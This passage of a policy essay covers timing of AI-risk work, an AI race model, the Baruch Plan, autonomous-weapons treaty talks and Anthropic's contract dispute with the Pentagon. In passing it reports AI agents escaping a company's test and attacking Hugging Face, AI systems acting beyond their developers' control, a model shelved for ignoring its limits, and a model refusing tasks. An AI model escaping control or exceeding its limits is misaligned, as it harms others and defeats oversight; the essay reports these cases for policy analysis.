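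Many early decisions, however, have little lasting effect. The Hague Convention of 1899 tried to ban poison gas projectiles, but armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Summerscales (2026) contrasts this with the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol had no means of enforcement either, but the major powers had by then seen what gas could do, and they largely kept to the agreement in the Second World War.

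### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting until people understand a technology's dangers makes it harder to change, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, customers and laws have adapted to it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Today we know about crashes and pollution, but millions of people live where they can't easily manage without a car.

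Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and prefer choices they can correct quickly and cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For example, a city that isn't sure about cars can keep its tram lines.

This advice works well for ordinary risks but less well for existential ones, because nobody can correct an existential catastrophe. A decision that could lead to one needs more evidence beforehand than a decision people can undo. The same caution applies to some safety measures. A world government with permanent power to stop AI research might prevent one catastrophe but become another if it went bad and nobody could remove it.

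### What to do early and what to leave until later

Collingridge's dilemma concerns how people control a technology. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked a related question about when an hour of work does the most good.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have moved on to another kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

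Other kinds of work are more valuable if people do them early. Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is going in the wrong direction, and an earlier correction prevents more wasted work. Self-improvement includes training and better-run organizations, which help for longer if they start sooner. Growth means using money or time now to have more of both later. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse. Serial depth matters when each stage of a project has to wait for the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about serial depth because the business examples he knew needed a head start of only a couple of years.

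| Consideration | Favors | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If AGI arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Waiting | Weak, because today's systems are probably similar to the ones that matter | Strong for research on particular systems |
| Course setting | Early work | Useful if people can change direction within a year or two | Very useful |
| Self-improvement | Early work | A short course pays off, but a new doctoral student may finish too late | Most training pays off |
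| Growth | Early work | Money earning 3 percent a year grows by about a tenth | The same money grows about 2.7 times |
| Serial depth | Early work | Long projects need to be under way already | Long projects have time, but shouldn't all wait for the last decade |

In 2014 Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. That decade is over, so even on his original schedule it is time for more research on specific risks.

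Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, later gave him a reason to start that research sooner. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra year of work matters more. Suppose researchers will have done 5,000 person-years of safety work by 2030 and 500,000 by 2060, and each doubling of the total reduces the risk by the same amount. An extra year of work done now is worth about 100 times as much if AGI arrives in 2030 as if it arrives in 2060. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2030 and otherwise arrives in 2060, about 92 percent of the expected benefit comes from the 2030 case. These figures are invented, and the advantage shrinks if early research is likely to be on the wrong problem.

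Nobody knows which date to plan for when preparing for AI that transforms the world. Ord's median estimate is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three years away to a hundred. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may do too little work that takes five years or more to have an effect. A book takes about five years, and he once thought it was too late to write another. But he gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

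Officials can misuse this uncertainty. A minister who hears that both 2030 and 2060 are credible may pick the more convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Another official may wait for the experts to agree, but they may not agree until the technology has arrived.

### A model of an AI race

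Ord's advice is for people trying to reduce the risk. AI developers who want to be careful may also fear losing to competitors who aren't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple mathematical game.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety. If µ is large, capability matters much more for winning than skipping precautions does.

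A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start with a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth about 0.9 to the team, so it gains about 0.009. But the cut also adds one percentage point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team does the same for the same reason.

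The teams keep cutting safety until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. Each team would be twice as well off if both had stayed at complete safety, but neither can bring that about alone.

More information raises the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the risk is 67 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to the size of its lead, because at any higher level its rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The lead averages one third, so the risk is again 67 percent.

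The table gives results from the formulas in the paper.

| Race | Nobody knows any capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. Learning more about capabilities never lowers the risk, because a team that finds out it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

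Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams, and steering research towards methods where cutting corners gives little advantage. They are more cautious about secrecy, because hiding capabilities can make it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach an agreement.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies. The model also assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, that everyone knows how much risk a given safety level brings, and that the race ends with a single winner. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator, and argued that teams may need some safety just to make AI that works. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the latter point, because customers have little use for a model that ignores its limits. But this incentive applies only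 to faults that a company can see before release.

The finding about information is the least useful for policy, because the model leaves out agreements between teams. Real rivals can make agreements, but they need to know enough about each other to check that everyone is keeping to the terms.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to end a race by the most drastic of these methods, putting all the dangerous work under a single organization. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, but many of its scientists expected others to build them soon. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study what happened for lessons about AI.

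The plan began as a report for the State Department in March 1946, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He and his colleagues thought that inspections alone would fail. They proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still have power stations under license. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the system broke down.

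Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. In his speech of June 14, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that ownership would make cheating easier to catch, because if only the authority could run dangerous plants, anyone else who ran one would plainly be breaking the rules. He also wanted swift punishment that no country could veto. He warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

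The plan would take effect in stages. An early stage was a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system worked. The Soviet Union would therefore take the first big risk. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, which put that risk on the United States. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the Security Council would keep its veto.

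On December 30 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Why it failed

Baruch's insistence on removing the veto probably mattered less than it seemed to, though it gets much of the blame. Critics pointed out at the time that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he found it hard to compromise.

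The order of the stages was a deeper problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. The plan required it to disclose its progress and supplies at the start, after which the United States could still back out.

Even a fairer order might not have helped. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest he doubted an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking alone would probably not have saved it. They caution that this is a single case, and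 that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

American officials also thought they had plenty of time. In September 1944, two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use what it had. Many policymakers preferred his view, and most were surprised when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Choosing the more comfortable forecast, as Ord's mayor does, risks the same kind of surprise.

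An earlier choice might have made more difference. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, and to start negotiating. They kept the bomb secret, which added to Soviet mistrust. But Soviet spies were already passing on information about the project, so openness might not have changed Stalin's mind.

### Which controls were still possible

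The Soviet test ended any chance of setting up controls while only one country had the bomb. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads. But other controls became possible later. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons, which led to the IAEA. The agency was a weaker version of the authority Oppenheimer had proposed, checking nuclear materials instead of owning them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

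Better technology also reduced the problem of inspections, because satellites, earthquake sensors and air samples let each side watch the other from a distance. The SALT treaties of the 1970s limited the superpowers' missiles but did not shrink their arsenals much. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, credits SALT with preparing the way for later treaties that made larger cuts. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes another solution, in which the two sides sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them.

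These successes had drawbacks. Summerscales notes that some countries, including India and Pakistan, used help with peaceful nuclear power to start weapons programs. The superpowers also built tens of thousands more weapons before they began to cut back, and people survived that period partly by luck.

The original plan might not have lasted even if Stalin had accepted it. It depended on uranium being rare, and by the 1950s geologists had found much more of it. Oppenheimer's group also hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but such fuel turned out to be impossible to make. Collingridge's dilemma applied to the controls as much as to the bomb. In 1946 a treaty was still worth trying because so few weapons existed, but nobody knew enough to get its details right. Baruch did at least propose regular reviews of which activities counted as dangerous.

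AI will probably be harder to control in this way. Private companies develop it, it already has uses throughout the economy, and software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to survive an attack and strike back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point of diminishing returns for AI. However, today's great powers know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and are less completely opposed.

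### A checklist for proposals

Five questions help show whether a proposal made now is likely to matter later. The table applies them to the Baruch Plan and American controls on chip exports. The answers on chips are judgments that others could reasonably dispute.

| Question | Baruch Plan | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Will it last? | Doubtful, because it relied on rare uranium and on rivals trusting each other | Only until China can make equally good chips |
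| Who can reverse it? | The United States could stop partway at little cost, but the Soviet Union could not take back what it had revealed | An American president can lift the controls, but can't undo the Chinese industry they encouraged |
| What capacity does it build? | An expert international agency | Skill at tracking chips, but also a stronger Chinese chip industry |
| What does its failure teach? | That inspections need to be possible without exposing a country to attack | Where chips leak out and how quickly China catches up |
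| Does it help under both early and late arrival? | Not directly comparable, but it had to start before a second country built a bomb | Probably yes for 2030, perhaps no for 2060 |

The question about reversal needs the most care because it has no single right answer. A rule has to survive changes of government to protect people for long, but it must still be possible to change it when it turns out to be wrong. The best arrangement is often a lasting institution that is required to review its own rules.

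Building technical capacity attracts less attention than signing a treaty. In the mid-1960s the physicist Bob Keepin started a program at Los Alamos to develop instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it. IAEA inspectors still train there. His work did not depend on the superpowers trusting each other, and it was useful whichever treaties they signed. Similarly, training people to test AI systems and finding ways to verify what a data center is doing would help a little if AGI arrived in 2030 and a lot if it arrived in 2060.

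A proposal can do badly on some of these questions and still be worth adopting. An emergency measure for 2030 doesn't have to work in 2060, as long as it doesn't make the later problem worse. The same test applies to the long-running talks on autonomous weapons and to the rules companies and states are writing for frontier AI.

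## Choosing rules for autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons since 2013, nine years before ChatGPT made AI an everyday political subject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones do not qualify, because a pilot watches the video and decides when to fire. A weapon can be autonomous without AI. Some people count the landmine, which explodes when someone steps on it, as the simplest example.

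Critics of autonomous weapons worry mainly about civilians and about who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In 2020 he argued that people concerned with existential risk should care about these weapons too. He thought that making rules for them would provide practice and a precedent for governing AGI, that some of them could kill on a mass scale, and that autonomous weapons would make war more likely.

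Aguirre did not want to ban every autonomous weapon. He worried most about small, lethal weapons that hunt people and less about those that attack crewed vehicles. He knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit the automatic guns and missiles that defend ships against incoming missiles.

### Could cheap drones kill on a nuclear scale?

Aguirre counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if a single person can use it to kill many people without an army's support. Rifles and tanks don't meet this definition, because killing more people with them takes more soldiers. A swarm of tiny drones, each with a small explosive charge and software for recognizing people, might meet it. The Future of Life Institute made the idea of such swarms famous in 2017 with a short film, *Slaughterbots*.

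He assumed that each drone would cost $100 and that half would succeed, which comes to $200 a death. Doubling this to pay for delivery gives $400, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He also cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb would kill about 200,000 people in San Francisco. If the warhead cost $100 million, that would be $500 a death, close to the figure for drones.

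The result depends on the price and the success rate, and the estimates of both could be far off. Only the top row of the table uses Aguirre's figures, and every row doubles the cost to account for delivery.

| Price of a drone | Share that succeed | Cost of one death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $400 | $40 million |
| $500 | 50% | $2,000 | $200 million |
| $500 | 10% | $10,000 | $1 billion |
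| $2,000 | 5% | $80,000 | $8 billion |

A commenter on Aguirre's essay thought the top row was unrealistic, because drones at that price could fly only about 100 meters and those with a range of several kilometers cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometers an hour, a swarm would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometers away. By then the noise and people's phones would have alerted others, and most people are indoors or in cars. Aguirre replied that the commenter was assuming that defenses would improve but weapons would not. He also thought small states and arms exporters were more likely sources of such weapons than terrorists working alone.

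Evidence from the war in Ukraine has since supported both views. Ukraine built more than a million small attack drones in 2024, at roughly $500 each, so a country can produce them in the numbers Aguirre had in mind. But human pilots steered most of them, and jamming and nets stopped many.

Aguirre also suggested that a 40-foot shipping container might hold enough drones to kill 100,000 people. At his success rate, that would take 200,000 drones. The container holds about 67 cubic meters, so each drone would have to be roughly the size of a soda can and could not carry much of a battery.

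Even if every assumption held, an attack of this size would be a horrifying crime but not a global catastrophe. Killing 10 percent of the world's population at $400 a death would take 1.6 billion drones and $320 billion. Cheap drones could therefore enable many more governments to kill on a mass scale, but they are not a plausible way to end humanity. The case for treating them as an existential issue has to rest on Aguirre's other two reasons.

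### Would they make war more likely?

Leaders may start fights more readily if they risk machines instead of soldiers, and more readily still if nobody can prove who sent the machines. Aguirre was more worried about fights that nobody meant to start. A commander needs an autonomous weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit that predictability, so each side has a reason to make its weapons faster and more flexible. If two such forces met, they might react to each other in ways neither side had foreseen, and too quickly for anyone to stop them.

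But autonomous weapons can also spare soldiers' lives by fighting in their place. Aguirre compared the two effects with a simple model. In the model, a war between human armies kills *N* soldiers and has a probability *Pn* of leading to a nuclear war that kills *M* people. If autonomous weapons fight instead, no soldiers die, but the probability of nuclear war becomes *Py*.

Expected deaths with soldiers = *N* + *Pn* × *M*

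Expected deaths with autonomous weapons = *Py* × *M*

Extra deaths from using autonomous weapons = (*Py* − *Pn*) × *M* − *N*

Aguirre gives the last line as (*Py* − *Pn*)(*M* − *N*), which is a slip. His version implies that autonomous weapons increase expected deaths if they raise the chance of nuclear war at all, but in the correct version they can still save lives on balance. If the weapons would save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the two effects cancel when the chance of nuclear war rises by 50,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.005 percentage points. That is one additional nuclear war for every 20,000 conflicts of this kind. With a rise of 0.001 points, the weapons would save 50,000 lives and cause 10,000 expected deaths from nuclear war. With a rise of one point, they would cause 10 million.

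The mistake barely affects Aguirre's conclusion, because even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh the lives automation might save. The commenter who doubted his drone figures tried a comparison over 30 years. About 87,000 people a year were then dying in wars that involved states, so preventing a quarter of those deaths through automation would save about 650,000 lives over that period. Aguirre cited estimates that put the chance of nuclear war in the next few decades at between 0.5 and 20 percent, with 1 to 7 billion deaths. Raising that chance by a tenth of its value (from 10 to 11 percent, for example) would cause between 500,000 and 140 million expected deaths. Automation would prevent more deaths than it caused only at the very bottom of this range.

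None of this shows that the chance of nuclear war would rise. The commenter thought it might fall, because leaders have less reason to retaliate for a destroyed machine than for dead soldiers. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a strike on Iran partly because it would have killed people in retaliation for the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But that was only one clash, and it left him time to think. A clash between two autonomous forces fighting within seconds would be more dangerous, and there is no record of one from which to judge the risk.

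RAND's researchers found no plausible way for a nuclear war to kill everyone, so this part of Aguirre's case concerns a global catastrophe more than an existential one. It is still his best reason for restricting autonomous weapons, because even a tiny probability of such a catastrophe justifies some caution.

### A rehearsal for governing AGI?

Governments developing autonomous weapons face many of the difficulties they would face with AGI. They work in secret, fear losing to a less restrained rival, and depend on systems whose behavior they can't fully predict. Aguirre noted that both technologies are dangerous at first because they are incompetent, and later because they are competent. He expected an agreement on weapons to be easier than one on AGI, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies were lobbying for them. The bodies that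 discuss civilian AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions, which are the hardest part, so governments would get no practice negotiating them there.

The commenter objected that a ban would be practice for prohibiting AGI forever, when humanity will probably want to develop it safely, and that armies would learn how to do that by building careful autonomous systems. Aguirre answered that nobody was asking for a ban on every type of autonomous weapon. Engineers could still learn from defensive and non-lethal systems, while governments learned to agree on which decisions people should never hand to a machine. This is a good defense of a partial ban, but it implies that engineers would learn less under a complete one.

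Another reader put the chance that AGI would come from work on science or commercial products at 30 percent or more, in which case a treaty about war would be the wrong tool. Aguirre accepted this, and said it made sense to prepare for several possibilities because nobody knew where AGI would come from. Six years later the objection looks stronger. Private companies build the most capable systems, and no weapons treaty would have applied to the agents that escaped from a company's own test and attacked Hugging Face.

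The same reader worried that countries have limited goodwill for such agreements and might use it up on one about weapons. Aguirre thought that agreements usually make later ones easier, though he admitted that political capital can run out. The SALT missile agreement, which prepared the way for deeper cuts, is one example that supports his view.

Another objection was that autonomy is too complex for a treaty, which has to be simple. For example, an army could comply with a rule requiring human approval by employing an officer who presses "confirm" whenever the machine proposes a target. Aguirre replied that armed forces will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever happens, so the choice is which policy. That is true, but it doesn't show that diplomats would write a better one. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs.

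Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a better model than the landmine treaty his critic had mentioned. The convention banned a whole class of weapons, and the biotechnology industry still prospered. But it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge biological weapons program after joining. This makes it a good precedent for declaring a weapon unacceptable but a poor one for catching cheats, and catching them would matter more with AGI.

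Using talks on autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for an AGI treaty can also go badly, a risk that neither Aguirre nor the commenters said much about. If governments spend 15 years on autonomous weapons and produce nothing binding, officials who oppose an AGI treaty can point to the failure. Countries that blocked the talks will have learned that they can do so with little consequence. A weak agreement could also do harm by letting ministers tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. Treaties can still follow a failed attempt, as they did after the Baruch Plan, but the delay can be long and dangerous.

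### The talks from 2013 to 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laser protocol is the most encouraging precedent because countries agreed to it in 1995, before armies had used such weapons in battle.

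Countries agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met informally in 2014. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 it endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

Progress was faster in 2026. On September 5, Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, citing AFP, that the experts had agreed on a text setting out elements of a possible agreement. The text did not specify whether that agreement would be binding. In October, 163 countries at the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

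A majority of that size isn't enough in Geneva, where all 128 members of the convention have to agree. If each had only a 1 percent chance of blocking a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that nobody blocked it would be 0.99^128, or about 28 percent. Real countries don't decide independently, and the actual opponents are well known, but the calculation shows why requiring consensus favors the countries that want the least regulation.

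The members held a review conference in Geneva from November 16 until early on November 21. They gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says the members settled on "develop" instead.

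News reports both overstated and understated the mandate. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), from Paraguay's ABC Color, reported that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, although some of them had refused the word "negotiations". Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, gave a more exact account in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She said the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, which had not happened, but the path to one was still open. No weapon became illegal that November, but the experts now have a deadline and a draft to start from, which they lacked for most of the previous 13 years.

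### What each side wants

About 100 countries want binding rules soon, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. More countries, 163, voted for negotiations in the General Assembly in October, because a country can favor talks without committing itself to a binding result and because many General Assembly members never joined the convention.

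The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most detailed proposal. In May 2021, it recommended in *Autonomous weapons* that countries prohibit some types and strictly regulate the rest. Its more specific text of March 2026 would prohibit weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against certain types of target, for a limited time, in a limited area, and where no civilians are present. Someone would have to supervise each weapon and be able to switch it off.

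After the conference, the Red Cross added an argument similar to Aguirre's. ABC Color quotes it as saying that concerns had grown during 2026 as AI systems showed they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The Hugging Face agents are an example. They are a reason to doubt a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon would not behave the same way, though they don't show that it would.

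The United States opposed binding rules. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomous functions could protect civilians, for instance by making strikes more accurate, and that countries should not stigmatize the technology. The Pentagon's directive, revised in January 2023, did not ban autonomous weapons but required that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It let officials decide what was appropriate.

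This argument has some force. A tired soldier can mistake a farmer for a fighter, and a machine that made this mistake less often would save lives. But accuracy depends on the target and the surroundings, and the countries that have the evidence rarely publish it. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Better aim also doesn't reduce the risk of escalation, and it would make a weapon that targets members of an ethnic group more dangerous.

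Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. In Geneva it objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organizers to cancel some formal meetings. Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing binding rules. These three countries make and use a great deal of the technology, so they would give up more under a treaty than most of its supporters would. That gives them a selfish motive to oppose one, but it also means an agreement without them would not cover many of the weapons that matter.

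China's position shows how much the reach of a ban on autonomous weapons depends on definitions. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but described them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would cover almost no real weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

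While diplomats argued about the law, Anthropic and the American military were fighting over a contract. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon for the use of its Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a later court opinion, the company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans.

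In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. The company refused on February 26, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In early March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually applied to companies with ties to hostile countries. The label stops other contractors from using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon also ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

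Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces a CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the department's side. He said that Anthropic forbade weapons development and battlefield management, and that the department could not rely on a supplier that refused the work it needed. The restrictions he described are broader than the two prohibitions in the court opinion. The department's position rests on the reasonable principle that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army fights. A commander also needs to know that a tool won't refuse a lawful order during an operation.

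But the Pentagon could have bought from another company without calling Anthropic a danger to national security. According to CNBC, it also kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Anthropic takes this conduct as evidence of punishment, though the continued use may also show how hard it is to replace a supplier during a war.

The courts have disagreed because the government used two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, which the First Amendment protects. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

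The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic could manipulate its software. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited cases where the model had refused tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved them. This account comes from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is sympathetic to Anthropic. By this reasoning, the government could apply the supply chain risk label to any company that trains and updates its own models, as every leading AI developer now does.

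On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the designation stands in the meantime. Anthropic complained that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

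In both rulings, the judges were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons are legal. People who cite the September decision as permission for these weapons have misread it.

The dispute also weakens an objection to Aguirre's argument, that AGI will come from private companies beyond the reach of rules about war, since office workers and armies now use the same models. It makes the Geneva talks more important too. If American contracts allow "any lawful use", the law is their only remaining limit, and a treaty that the United States joined would tighten every such contract at once.

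A company's refusal protects people much less reliably. The next chief executive can drop it, and a competitor can take the contract, which is the pressure described by the racing model in the previous section. Refusing is expensive, but a company can evidently survive it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, and that it still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19.

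### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. The United States had already made it national policy in 2022.

A 1983 incident shows why a human decision can matter. Soviet satellites reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches, and a system that followed their data would have reported an attack.

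The Lima statement rests only on the word of two leaders. It has no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't include Russia or the other nuclear powers. Neither government wanted to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway, so they gave up little by promising not to. The promise was still worth making, because each side can now plan on the assumption that the other has at least publicly ruled this out, and because officials have a text to extend.

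The statement's larger gap is that it doesn't cover what happens before the decision. AI could sort the satellite data, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to say yes or no. The president would then be like the officer who always presses "confirm". Petrov was useful because he had his own idea of what an attack should look like and was willing to distrust the machine. Human control of nuclear weapons also wouldn't prevent two autonomous conventional forces from starting the crisis. A better agreement would also cover warning systems and require that a person have enough time and independent evidence to disagree.

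### Comparing the options

Governments can adopt a complete ban, a partial ban or non-binding norms, or they can rely on existing law. The table compares how each option would deal with Aguirre's three concerns. Its entries are judgments, and the last column could change before 2028.

| Option | Mass killing | Accidental escalation | Practice for governing AGI | Prospects after Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
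| Complete ban | Strong protection if countries obey it | Strong protection if countries obey it | Shows that rivals can give up a useful technology, but not how to use one safely | Almost none |
| Partial ban | Strong if it covers weapons that hunt people | Some, through limits on area, time and targets | The closest match, because countries must define and detect dangerous systems | Possible, but Russia and the United States can block it |
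| Non-binding norms | Weak | Useful if rivals warn each other and share procedures | Builds habits and contacts, but no enforcement | Good |
| Existing law | Forbids attacks on civilians, but doesn't limit stockpiles | Little | Little | Already in force |

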